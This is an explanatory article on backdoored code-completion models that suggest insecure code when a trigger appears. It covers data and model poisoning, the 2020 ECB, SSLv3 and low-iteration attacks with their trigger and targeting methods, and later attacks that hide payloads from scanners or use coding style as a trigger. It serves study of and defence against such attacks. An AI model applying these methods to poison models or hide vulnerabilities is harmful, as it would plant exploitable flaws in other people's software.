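# Backdoored code-completion models that insert vulnerabilities on a trigger

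## How code models are trained and how they can be poisoned

A backdoored code-completion model suggests ordinary code in most settings and insecure code when its input contains a chosen cue. Code-completion models, also called code-suggestion models, predict the next piece of code from the code already written. Programmers usually see the suggestions as grey text in an editor and accept or ignore them. In 2020, security researchers showed that adding crafted files to the public code used to train such models can steer what they later suggest. In 2024, AI-safety researchers deliberately built a similar backdoored model to test whether safety training would remove a fault that appears only under certain conditions.

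### Predicting the next token

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens: short chunks, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a programmer has typed this much of a Python function:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) /
```

A model trained on a lot of Python might give `len` a probability of 90 per cent and spread the rest over alternatives such as `2` or `count`. The editor adds `len` to the text and runs the model again, then repeats this step to get `(`, `values` and `)`, each of which is nearly certain. The programmer sees the four predictions as one suggestion, `len(values)`.

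Developers train the model on existing files by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token at each position. For a file of tokens x₁ … xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t.

In *You Autocomplete Me*, the paper behind the 2020 attack, Schuster, Song and colleagues contrast this with an older kind of completion, which used variables' types to list the names that could legally appear at the cursor. The neural model instead ranks continuations by how likely they are given its training files. The formula does not reward safe code, so if most of the files that reach a certain point continue insecurely, the insecure continuation is the correct prediction.

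The models in the 2020 attack used only the code before the cursor as context, but newer ones often use the code after it too. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina et al., 2025) describes the completion models that JetBrains built for its editors. For half of the training files, JetBrains split the text into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the end to the front, and trained the model to predict the middle last. This is still next-token prediction, but on reordered text. Code after the cursor can now affect the suggestion, so in principle a trigger could be placed there too.

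### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Code models are usually trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. JetBrains pretrained a model on about 4 trillion tokens, mostly public code under permissive licences with some Wikipedia text, which took about 14 days on 256 graphics processors. Few organisations can afford that, so many start from a model someone else has pretrained.

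Fine-tuning continues training on examples suited to one task, usually far fewer of them. JetBrains is a partial exception because its engineers reused the same raw datasets, but cut the examples at the boundaries of functions and loops and added code from elsewhere in each project. The average length of a suggestion then fell from 16 lines to 7 or 8. A second, shorter round of training can evidently change a model's suggestions considerably, which is as useful to an attacker as to a vendor.

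Most of the code used to train completion models is written by people the models' developers don't know. According to Schuster and colleagues, developers typically choose popular repositories (collections of a project's files) by their star rating on GitHub, a code-hosting site. At the time of that paper, about 600 stars put a Python repository among the top 5,000 in GitHub's archive, and any user can give a star. Developers clean the code they collect, but this may not remove insecure code. Pavlichenko and colleagues list two cleaning steps for their raw data, filtering by licence and removing personal information, and a file of insecure code could pass both.

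### Vulnerabilities and static analysis

A vulnerability is a fault that someone can exploit to make a program do what its owner did not intend, such as hand over passwords or run an outsider's commands. Vulnerable code normally runs and often passes its tests. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of weakness types. A vulnerability is an instance of such a weakness in a particular program. CWE-89, for example, covers programs that paste a user's text into a database query without neutralising it, so that the text can act as a command. CWE-327 covers broken or risky cryptography.

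Static analysis means checking code for known faults without running it. Tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL report lines that match rules describing suspicious patterns. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, a later paper on poisoning code models, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues found that a single published Semgrep rule picked out every file that a straightforward attack had planted in the training data. But such tools generally skip comments, and they miss things that are obvious to a person. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, give the example of the condition sin(x) < −2, which can never hold because a sine never falls below −1. The industrial compiler clang does not detect this, even at its highest optimisation setting.

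### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. The payload is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest; Schuster and colleagues call it the bait.

Almost anything in the input can serve as a trigger. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used dead code, lines that never run or never change the result, and found that varying it from file to file worked almost as well as repeating one fixed piece. Their models predicted function names instead of completing code, so the result is more relevant to triggers than to payloads. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives the example of a phrase in a docstring, the description at the head of a Python function, that leads a model to write code with certificate checks switched off, so the program doesn't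 verify which server it has reached. In the 2020 attack, the trigger was ordinary code, such as the point where a programmer picks an encryption mode. The poisoned model then suggested ECB, which leaks patterns in the data. In the 2024 experiment, the trigger was the year stated in the prompt.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) draws three conditions from earlier work: a poisoned program must compile, it must behave as the original did, and its trigger must be rare in natural code, so that nobody sets it off by accident. A rare trigger suits an attacker who will supply it later. The 2020 attackers could not control what the victim typed, so they instead needed a trigger that occurs naturally in other people's code. They also allowed planted files that didn't work, as long as the syntax was correct, because nobody has to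 run a training file.

The term "backdoor" predates machine learning and is still used for code in a program that gives someone secret access. A reviewer can in principle read that code. In open-source projects, as Schuster and colleagues point out, each line of production code traces back to a particular developer's change and goes through review. A backdoor in a model is in the weights rather than in a line of code, and version-control systems typically do not track the weights' history. If a programmer accepts a payload the model suggests, the model's backdoor has put a vulnerability into a program.

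An adversarial example also makes a model misbehave on chosen inputs, but the attacker alters the input at the time of use instead of the model, exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. To attack a code model this way, the attacker would have to get crafted text into the file the victim is editing. Some definitions blur the distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in their chapter on predictive systems that a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. That fits an image classifier, where someone has to put the sticker on the sign, but not the 2020 attack, in which the victim's own code triggered the backdoor.

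### Data poisoning and model poisoning

An attacker can plant a backdoor by two routes, and they differ in what the attacker must control.

To poison training data, an attacker needs to control only some of the examples. The attacker publishes files and waits for a developer to collect them. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi describe the poisoned dataset as a large clean part, made of ordinary pairs of input x and output y, and a small part made of pairs t(x), r(y), where t inserts the trigger and r changes the output to what the attacker wants. The model learns to associate the trigger with the changed output because that is the easiest way to predict the small part correctly. In the earlier work on images that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi cite, attackers controlled between 5 and 20 per cent of the data, while Aghakhani and colleagues report experiments that poisoned only 0.2 per cent of a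 fine-tuning set.

Model poisoning requires control of the model itself. The attacker fine-tunes the model on crafted files or edits its weights directly, then releases it. Anyone who hosts the model behind an editor plugin, runs the training server, or publishes a pretrained model for others to build on can do this. A model poisoner can choose how long to train and can check the result before release, whereas a data poisoner never sees the training run, in which their files are mixed with everyone else's. But far more people can publish a repository than can tamper with a vendor's weights.

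There is little evidence that anyone has poisoned a code model in the wild. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in practice, and the real cases they describe concern Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new submissions after release, which gave attackers repeated chances. If a code model learns from a snapshot of public repositories, the attacker has to plant the poisoned code before the snapshot is taken.

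### The formal pattern

Write C(y | x) for the probability that a clean model gives to continuation y after input x, and B(y | x) for the same probability in the backdoored model. The attacker wants two things:

- For inputs x without the trigger, B(y | x) ≈ C(y | x).
- For inputs x with the trigger, B(payload | x) is well above C(payload | x).

The probability of a payload of several tokens, B(payload | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a payload has three tokens, each with a probability of 90 per cent, its overall probability is about 73 per cent.

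Papers differ in how strictly they state this. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define the success rate of a backdoor as the probability, over inputs drawn from the data, that the model's output on t(x) equals r(y) exactly. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* requires this match with high probability, and also requires performance on clean inputs to stay close to that of an unpoisoned model. Close performance is a weaker condition than the first line above, because two models can have the same average score and still disagree on many inputs.

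A backdoored model has to behave normally when the trigger is absent. If it completes ordinary code badly, people will not use it, and if it suggests the payload everywhere, testers who look for the payload will have many chances to notice it. For the attack to work, the model also has to suggest the payload more often when the trigger is present than a clean model would. The comparison is needed because clean models write insecure code too. Aghakhani and colleagues cite studies in which GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, neither of them deliberately poisoned, made potentially dangerous suggestions.

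Testing for a backdoor requires comparing how often the suspect model and a clean model suggest insecure code, with and without the suspected trigger. Suppose the suspect model suggests an insecure call in 60 per cent of prompts that contain the trigger. If the rate is also 60 per cent without the trigger, the model is just bad at security. If the rate is 5 per cent without it, the model may have a backdoor, but a clean model might show the same jump, perhaps because the trigger is typical of old and careless code. The difference is evidence of something in the suspect model's training only if the clean model stays near 5 per cent in both conditions.

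### From images to code

This kind of attack comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on images the trainer has not seen. They added altered copies of training images, with false labels, to the training set. In their first experiment, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and when the attack targeted a single wrong digit, it failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images. A second network classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed limits when the image carried a small sticker, and it made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor partly survived retraining. After the researchers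 adapted a US sign network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean images and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones.

A classifier picks one label from a short list, and any harm comes when a machine acts on that label. A programmer, by contrast, sees a code model's suggestion before accepting it, so the payload has to look plausible where it appears. Schuster and colleagues therefore chose insecure options that programmers already pick by mistake. Once a programmer accepts a vulnerable line, it stays in the program even if the trigger is removed or the model is replaced.

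Scoring also changes, because a stop sign has one right label but a function can be finished in many secure and insecure ways, so a researcher needs a rule for what counts as the payload. The success rate defined above measures only the model's output. Harm also requires that the programmer accept the suggestion, that review miss it, and that somebody exploit the result. Vendors measure the first of these steps with what Pavlichenko and colleagues define as an acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users take. For planted payloads, Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the victim accepts suggestions with little vetting, citing in support a study by Perry and colleagues in which people with access to a code-suggestion model produced more vulnerabilities than people without it. That study makes carelessness plausible, but it concerns ordinary assistants and doesn't show how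 often a programmer would accept any particular payload.

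## The 2020 autocomplete attack, with ordinary code as the trigger

*You Autocomplete Me* appeared online in 2020. Schuster and colleagues presented it in August 2021 at the USENIX Security Symposium, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. The attacker in the paper wants to weaken a program that someone else is writing on a computer the attacker can't reach. The attacker does all the tampering before the model ships, and afterwards has no access to the model or to what people type into it.

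This rules out an artificial trigger such as dead code, so the attack relies on code that developers write anyway, where they make a choice that affects security. It also rules out attacks like the one in *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which puts malicious text into the context the model reads during use.

The attacker needs to know little about the model. It helps to know whether comments affect its suggestions, which Schuster and colleagues learned about Deep TabNine, a commercial completion tool, by testing it. Poisoning is not always the easiest attack, since someone who controls a closed-source editor plugin can hide a conventional backdoor in its code. Poisoning the model makes more sense when the plugin's code is open and other people review it.

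In the slides for their talk, Schuster and colleagues write that these attacks are "not backdoors" because the attacker doesn't change the input. Under the broader definition given earlier, the targeted version is clearly a backdoor, since the same line of code gets a different suggestion in the victim's repository than elsewhere. The untargeted version is less clear because an encryption mode is a sensible suggestion only where someone is choosing one. That leaves no useful way to test the model without the trigger, so it can only be compared with a clean model.

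### Three insecure options

The paper has three payloads. Each is an option that a standard Python library accepts, so the program still runs.

**ECB mode.** A block cipher such as AES encrypts a message in 16-byte blocks, and the programmer chooses a mode that determines how it treats successive blocks. Electronic codebook mode (ECB) encrypts every block separately under the same key, as cᵢ = E(pᵢ), so equal message blocks produce equal encrypted blocks, which an eavesdropper can see. Cipher block chaining (CBC), which the clean models usually suggested, hides these repeats by mixing in the previous encrypted block, so that cᵢ = E(pᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁), with a starting value in place of c₀. According to NIST, the US standards institute, its national vulnerability database counts using ECB for confidential information as a severe vulnerability. NIST has decided to limit its approval of the mode to uses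 that other standards specifically allow. But ECB is still listed as an option alongside CBC, and programmers still choose it by mistake.

**SSLv3** is version 3 of SSL, the predecessor of TLS. Both protocols protect connections between computers. The internet standard *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) states that SSLv3 "MUST NOT be used". An attacker can exploit the way it pads messages to recover the plaintext, and the fix relies on a feature that only TLS has. In Python, the insecure option is called `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` and the most common option is called `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which, despite its name, refuses SSL versions 2 and 3 and uses TLS. A developer who knows the common option could easily mistake the insecure one for a variant of it, especially as some of Python's own client functions used SSLv3 by default until 2016.

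Programs often turn a password into an encryption key by hashing it many times, and the attack makes the model suggest too few iterations. With n iterations, each password guess takes an attacker n times as much work. Schuster and colleagues took their recommended minimum of 1,000 from guidance published in 2010, and their slides show a poisoned model suggesting 1. Recommendations have since risen sharply. Security Boulevard's *bcrypt vs argon2 vs scrypt vs pbkdf2 a 2026 decision framework* (2026) gives 600,000 iterations with the SHA-256 hash and 210,000 with SHA-512. The paper's example function call uses 10,000 iterations of SHA-512, which is now far too few. Any whole number is valid here, and a small one doesn't look wrong to a non-expert.

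Schuster and colleagues mention other possible payloads they did not test, including off-by-one errors and string functions that don't check memory bounds. They argue that almost any vulnerability created by slightly corrupting a common coding pattern could serve as a payload.

### Tying the payload to one repository

In an untargeted attack, the poisoned files only need to use an insecure option where code would normally use a secure one. A model trained on enough of them will suggest the insecure option to everyone. A targeted attack is meant to affect only one repository, developer or company, so the model must also learn when to suggest the insecure option.

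Many projects have some text that appears in most of their files and almost nowhere else, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or the name of a module that the files all import. The models in the paper read only the code before the cursor, so this text also has to be near the top of the file. In a repository called Sugar Tensor, one line naming the author identified 92 per cent of the files. In vj4, a platform for programming contests, two module names covered 77 per cent. None of 1,000 files sampled from other repositories matched either set. Among more than 200 test repositories, three such features were enough to cover over half of the files in about 60 per cent of the repositories, or 50 per cent when comments were excluded.

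In the poisoned files, the line that chooses the encryption mode ends in ECB when the identifying text is present and in a secure mode such as CBC when it is absent. The researchers usually made both kinds of file from the same originals, so little apart from the identifying text helps the model predict the ending, and training pushes it towards using that text. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker wants B(ECB | x) to be high when x contains both the trigger and the target's identifying text, and no higher than C(ECB | x) when x contains only the trigger.

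The first two payloads usually also had a third class of files, which used other parts of the same library normally. Without these files, a model might learn to suggest an encryption mode whenever the AES module appears, even where a mode makes no sense.

The model might have memorised particular lines from the target's files instead of the identifying name in them. Schuster and colleagues checked this by hand and found that the poisoned models still suggested the payload in new files, where the name appeared in lines that were not in the poisoned data.

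### The two models and the training data

The researchers attacked two completion models they had trained themselves. One used GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI with over 100 million parameters (weights). It reads code as plain text, including the comments. The other followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its IntelliCode extension. Pythia reads a program as a tree of its grammatical parts, with the comments removed, and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot, as in `os.listdir`. The third payload could not apply to Pythia because the iteration count is a number, not an attribute.

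The researchers took 3,400 of the most-starred Python repositories with suitable files from a 2020 archive of GitHub. They used 2,800 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Training each model took 12 to 15 hours on one graphics card. Most attacks used 800 files for each class of poisoned examples, or 800 to 2,400 files in total.

To imitate a real editor, the researchers combined the model with static analysis. If the analysis showed that only certain attributes could follow, they discarded everything else and rescaled the probabilities. For an allowed option a, the reported confidence is

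p′(a) = p(a) / Σ p(b),

where the sum runs over all allowed options b. So a confidence of 100 per cent in ECB means that, once the model has to choose among the attributes of the AES module, practically all the remaining probability is on ECB. The raw probability of those tokens could be lower.

### The basicRAT case

The paper works through three real repositories. One of them, basicRAT, is a small research version of a remote access Trojan, a program that lets someone control another computer. It encrypts its messages with AES, and the function that does so contains this line:

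```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
```

The attack used model poisoning on GPT-2. The trigger was a standard line declaring the file's text encoding, followed by a gap and an empty comment. The declaration alone appears in about 10 per cent of training files, but the whole pattern occurred in only 0.1 per cent of sampled files. Code that chooses an AES mode appears in 2 per cent of repositories. If the two are unrelated, about 2 in 100,000 repositories would contain both by accident (0.001 × 0.02), which is the paper's estimate.

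Before the attack, the model's suggestions after `AES.` were CBC at 91.7 per cent, ECB at 3.8, CTR (another secure mode when used properly) at 2.6, and two others below 1 per cent. After the attack, ECB rounded to 100.0 per cent. The developer chooses a mode again in the decryption function further down the file, but the first suggestion matters most because the clean model mostly repeats the developer's earlier choice there.

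In files outside the targeted repositories, average confidence in ECB instead fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. This evidence is limited, however, because the researchers found only four such files that chose an encryption mode.

The other two cases had similar results. For NetEase, a music downloader whose files open with a comment containing the project's name, confidence in ECB rose from 3.8 to 100 per cent. For Remi, a library for building web interfaces, the attack targeted the protocol version, and confidence in SSLv3 rose from 6.0 to 98.2 per cent. In other projects, confidence in SSLv3 fell from 12.4 to 0.7 per cent, although it entered the top five suggestions in two of the four files.

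Clean models also make some suggestions with 100 per cent confidence, so that level of confidence alone does not reveal an attack. After `import numpy as`, for instance, a clean model suggests `np` with almost complete confidence. Both projects that used AES had weaknesses before anyone attacked the model. An anonymous reviewer of the paper noticed that basicRAT does not validate messages before it decrypts them, and that NetEase uses a fixed starting value where it should use a random one.

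### Targeting at a larger scale

Three repositories are too few to estimate a success rate, so Schuster and colleagues ran a larger test. They chose ten repositories with at least 30 files each and inserted lines that call for one of the security choices into those files. They then counted how often the payload was the model's top suggestion, and did the same in files from other repositories.

Without a target, model poisoning of GPT-2 made ECB the top suggestion in 100 per cent of test files, up from zero. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, and the table shows the share of files in which the payload was the top suggestion after them. For the clean models, this share never exceeded 4 per cent.

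| Model | Route | Payload | Targeted files | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Model poisoning | ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 | Model poisoning | SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 | Model poisoning | Few iterations | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Data poisoning | ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 | Data poisoning | SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2 | Data poisoning | Few iterations | 37.7% | 25.4% |
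| Pythia | Model poisoning | ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia | Model poisoning | SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% |
| Pythia | Data poisoning | ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia | Data poisoning | SSLv3 | 96.7% | 11.7% |

Model poisoning raised GPT-2's average confidence in ECB from 8.4 to 73.1 per cent in the targeted files and lowered it from 7.7 to 0.3 per cent in the others. Schuster and colleagues describe the drop as immunising the model outside the target. Someone who audited this model's choice of encryption mode on a random sample of public code would wrongly conclude that it was safer than the clean model.

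The top-five rate is less informative for this payload. There are few modes to choose from, so the clean GPT-2 already listed ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file, and the attack could only change ECB's rank.

### Why targeted data poisoning leaked

When the attacker could only add files to the training data, the attack was much less confined to the targeted files. ECB was the top suggestion in 49.5 per cent of targeted files, but also in 22.0 per cent of other files. The paper calls this leakage. SSLv3 and the low iteration counts leaked at least as much in GPT-2.

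A simple calculation helps to explain the pattern. Suppose that the model ignores the identifying text altogether and gives ECB the same probability q at every poisoned choice of mode. Half of these examples end in ECB and half in the secure mode, so its average loss on them is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = ½. Such a model would suggest ECB with about 50 per cent confidence to everybody. A model that used the identifying text perfectly would be near 100 per cent in the targeted repository and near zero elsewhere. The data-poisoned GPT-2 averaged 48.7 per cent in the targeted files and 32.0 per cent in the others, which is a lot closer to the model that ignores the text. (The ordinary files in the training data, in which ECB is rare, would pull both numbers down somewhat.) It had evidently learned that ECB had become common, but only weakly learned where.

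The difference in training probably explains much of this. A model poisoner fine-tunes on the crafted files alone, for five passes in the case of GPT-2, and scores the model only on the predictions that matter to the attack. In data poisoning, GPT-2 made one pass through all the training code, where the few tokens that mattered to the attacker were diluted by everything else in 2,800 repositories. The researchers tried to compensate by raising the number of files to 3,000 in each of two classes and repeating the identifying text within the files, but the attack still leaked.

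The two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable, because for data poisoning the researchers trained each GPT-2 model with three attacks at once and assigned only three repositories to each payload, compared with ten in the model-poisoning test. Some of the gap may come from the choice of repositories. But the leakage appears with all three payloads in GPT-2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

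Leakage makes the attack more likely to be discovered, because many more people see the insecure suggestion and any of them might report it. It also means that an attack aimed at one company can put vulnerabilities into unrelated programs.

### Pythia and the ECB payload

The untargeted ECB attack had little effect on Pythia's top suggestion, which was ECB in 0.1 per cent of test files after model poisoning and in none after data poisoning. But the share of files with ECB among the top five suggestions rose from 72.8 per cent before poisoning to 100 per cent after model poisoning and 91.8 per cent after data poisoning.

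Pythia gave both ECB and SSLv3 almost no probability before the attack, yet model poisoning took SSLv3 from zero to the top suggestion in 92.7 per cent of files. A low starting probability alone therefore doesn't explain the weaker result for ECB. A difference in the poisoned files may matter more. The researchers added an import of the `ssl` module for SSLv3 but no import for ECB, because the encryption mode can belong to several modules. Pythia relies on the types of variables where static analysis can infer them, so without an import it may have had too little information to connect the poisoned examples with the AES module in the tests. This explanation is a guess, and the paper has no experiment to test it.

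The targeted results are even odder. With model poisoning, the targeted ECB attack on Pythia reached 27.3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the untargeted attack, although the model had to learn a more complicated rule. For SSLv3, data poisoning reached 96.7 per cent in the targeted files, compared with 58.2 per cent for model poisoning, even though model poisoning gives the attacker more control. It is therefore fair to say that model poisoning is stronger for GPT-2, but this does not always hold.

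### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The main measure of usefulness was how often the model's top five suggestions included the attribute the developer had actually used. The clean GPT-2 model scored 92.7 per cent and the clean Pythia 88.5. Model poisoning usually lowered the score by less than one percentage point. The targeted ECB attacks lowered it most, to 91.1 for GPT-2 and 86.5 for Pythia. Even these drops were smaller than the gap between the two clean models, so a user would probably not notice them.

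Data poisoning did not measurably lower the models' scores on this measure. The poisoned GPT-2 models scored between 92.6 and 92.9 per cent, and the Pythia models between 88.5 and 88.8. A model poisoner who has the training data can also avoid a measurable drop by retraining from scratch with the crafted files mixed in, but the attack is then weaker.

However, an average over all attributes can hide damage near the payload. The researchers also tested other attributes in the same two modules, where the right answer was neither the payload nor its secure counterpart. After data poisoning, the share of correct top suggestions fell from 41 to 29 per cent for the `ssl` module and from 60 to 50 per cent for AES. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, which left out the files meant to protect these predictions, it fell from 21 per cent to zero. Model poisoning, which included those files, lowered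 the share by only 3 percentage points for `ssl`. It apparently raised the AES share to almost 100 per cent, but this means little because the AES test contained just one attribute to predict.

### How far the results carry over

The models were small by the standards of a few years later. Each completion was a single name or number, usually picked from a list that static analysis had already narrowed, so the attacker never had to make the model write several lines of working code that contained a fault. This setup suits the completion tools of 2020, but it doesn't show that a model that writes whole functions would be equally easy to steer. Later attacks have tried harder tasks. *Poison with Style* (2026), for example, has large code models fill in entire missing functions and covers five types of CWE weakness.

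Single insecure options are still a danger, though. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack made through user feedback to a chatbot, in which the payload was one argument that turns off certificate checks in a Python web request. After the attack, the model chose the insecure version over a secure one 53 per cent of the time. That is a modest rate for a choice between two, but the attacker had no access to the training code.

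The larger tests by Schuster and colleagues also used artificial files. The researchers inserted the security-relevant line at a random place, so the rest of the file might be unrelated to encryption. In real code, a key and some text to encrypt would normally come before such a line, and this context could make the model more or less likely to suggest the payload. The three case studies avoid this problem but are a small sample.

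The researchers also simplified the targeting by extracting the identifying text from the same files they used to test the attack. An actual attacker would work from an older version of the project, because the code to be completed does not exist yet. Schuster and colleagues reply that a feature found in dozens of a project's files will very likely appear in the next one too. That seems right for a copyright notice or a core module, but for something like basicRAT's blank comment, it depends on whether the developers keep up the habit.

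The paper also tested several defences, with poor results or a notable loss of accuracy. It did not test the developers.

### Whether developers take the suggestion

To argue that people would accept the payloads, Schuster and colleagues cited indirect evidence from studies in which programmers had copied insecure code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) later observed actual developers using poisoned tools.

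Thirty professionals from three companies took part in the study, in three groups of ten. One group had a completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Another had a generation tool, which wrote a whole snippet from a description in English. The third had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a poisoned version of CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and the participants did not know about the poisoning. One task was to encrypt social security numbers with AES, and both tools suggested ECB mode for it.

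Three of the 10 developers using the completion tool accepted ECB, as did 8 of the 10 using the generation tool. In the group without a tool, 1 of the 9 who finished the task chose ECB. The generation tool clearly made a difference. The completion tool is the closer match to the 2020 attack, but with groups this small, the difference between 3 in 10 and 1 in 9 doesn't establish much.

The recordings help explain the low rate. Most people in the completion group began by searching the web for an example. Five pasted code they had found, and the tool offers no suggestion when someone pastes a complete snippet. Three others retyped what they had read and tended to ignore the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. Many of these developers had made their decision before the model could influence them, whereas the tests in the 2020 paper always queried the model at the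 point of decision.

One developer had already chosen the secure CBC mode, but while fixing an unrelated error he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB without question. He and the other two participants who accepted ECB from the completion tool all worked in security. None of the six participants in the completion-tool group without a security background accepted it, apparently because they followed examples from the web that happened to be safe.

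Oh and colleagues caution that the tasks were unrelated to the participants' own work, so they may have cared less about security than they would when building a real product. Several participants said they were short of time and checked only whether the code ran.

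## Later attacks, with hidden payloads and coding style as a trigger

The files that Schuster and colleagues planted in 2020 contained the insecure option, so the poisoned model only had to reproduce it. Some later attacks leave part of the payload out of the planted files, and others use a trigger with no fixed wording. These attacks give some evidence about whether a poisoned model learns a particular string, a rule for building one, or a general property of code such as its layout.

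### Hiding the payload in the training data

Aghakhani and colleagues tested three attacks on the same models. The first, SIMPLE, follows the 2020 method, so a scanner can find the planted files.

In the second attack, COVERT, the whole planted file sits inside a comment or docstring, which scanners generally skip. The attack works only if the model reproduces the commented payload as working code. A defender can still find the payload by searching the raw text.

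The third attack, TrojanPuzzle, leaves the most suspicious word, W, out of the planted payloads. The attack works only if W also appears elsewhere in the files where programmers face the relevant choice, for example in an import line at the top. In each planted file, the same random word replaces W in both places, such as "apple" in one file and "river" in another. The planted payloads therefore never contain W, but they always repeat the word from the import line.

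Learning this pattern lowers a model's training loss. Suppose the random word is one of V equally likely words. A model that doesn't use the import line and hasn't memorised the file has a loss of at least log V on that word, on average. Copying the word from the import line can bring the loss close to zero. A real developer's file has W in the import line, so a model that has learned to copy will complete the payload with W. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this copying to attention, the part of a language model that lets each prediction draw on earlier tokens.

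The attack fails if the victim's code doesn't already contain W. For one payload, 98 per cent of the relevant files contained the necessary word, but for another only 37 per cent contained the necessary characters.

### Did the model learn a rule?

The researchers attacked the 350-million-parameter and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. They chose four vulnerabilities: cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run scripts in other people's browsers; path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder; SQL injection; and the unsafe loading of data, which can let an attacker run commands.

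For each vulnerability, the researchers cut off 40 unseen files just before the secure code and had the model continue them. They sampled 50 suggestions at each of three levels of randomness and reported results for the level at which the attack did best. A suggestion counted as a success only if it contained the exact weakness they had planted.

In the main test, the researchers poisoned 160 of the 80,000 fine-tuning files (0.2 per cent), using 16 copies of each of ten original files. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one suggestion contained the payload, averaged over the four vulnerabilities and three passes through the data.

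| Attack | 350M model, 10 suggestions | 350M model, 50 suggestions | 350M model, 10 suggestions, 0.1% poisoned | 2.7B model, 10 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 56.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% | 20.00% | 18.54% |

One success in ten is a lenient standard, since a programmer usually sees a single suggestion, but it allows a comparison between the attacks. COVERT did almost exactly as well as SIMPLE, so whether the payload appeared as code or inside a comment evidently made little difference.

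TrojanPuzzle succeeded about half as often. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model suggested the payload at least once in ten attempts for 12.5 per cent of the path traversal prompts, 2.5 per cent of the SQL prompts and none of the others, an average of 3.75 per cent, so the planted files had an effect. But a model fine-tuned on clean Python would have been a better comparison, because ordinary Python also contains some of these payloads.

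This also complicates the claim that the model produced code that was absent from its training data. The planted files lacked the full payload, but the rest of the training data may have contained it. In the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, the path traversal payload occurred 504 times, the data-loading payload 87 times and the scripting payload only 7 times. They expect a similar pattern in the data that Salesforce used for CodeGen. All three attacks were least successful with the scripting payload, and the researchers attribute this to its rarity.

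The model may therefore have relied on both a copying rule and some prior exposure to the complete payload. A stricter test would use an invented word for W, so that the full payload could not occur in anyone else's code. Without such a test, TrojanPuzzle is good evidence that removing the payload from the planted files doesn't prevent the attack, but weaker evidence that the model learned a general substitution rule.

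Longer training weakened the attacks, which surprised the researchers. In the path traversal test, SIMPLE's success rate fell from 72.5 per cent after two passes to 45 per cent after ten, and TrojanPuzzle's fell from 52.5 to 17.5 per cent. What TrojanPuzzle teaches the model seems less stable than a plain association between a context and a payload.

The researchers also tried a targeted attack, which tied the path traversal payload to an author's name at the top of the file. After one pass, at least one of 50 suggestions contained the payload for about 81 per cent of prompts, averaged over the three attacks. All the reported rates are for prompts that contained the name, so they don't show whether the payload leaked into other people's code, as it had in the 2020 experiments.

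In *CodeBreaker* (2024), Yan and colleagues showed that an attacker could also disguise the payload itself from scanners.

### Coding style as a trigger

The trigger in *Poison with Style* is the layout of the developer's code, such as its indentation and line breaks. Formatters such as Black and Yapf apply layout rules automatically without changing what the code does. In a review of GitHub's 100 most popular Python repositories, after some exclusions, 68 per cent explicitly required contributors to follow a style. A developer whose formatter produces that layout therefore supplies the trigger in every file, without any action by the attacker.

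In this model-poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and publishes the result as a secure coding assistant. The researchers mainly used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and trained a separate poisoned version for each of five weaknesses.

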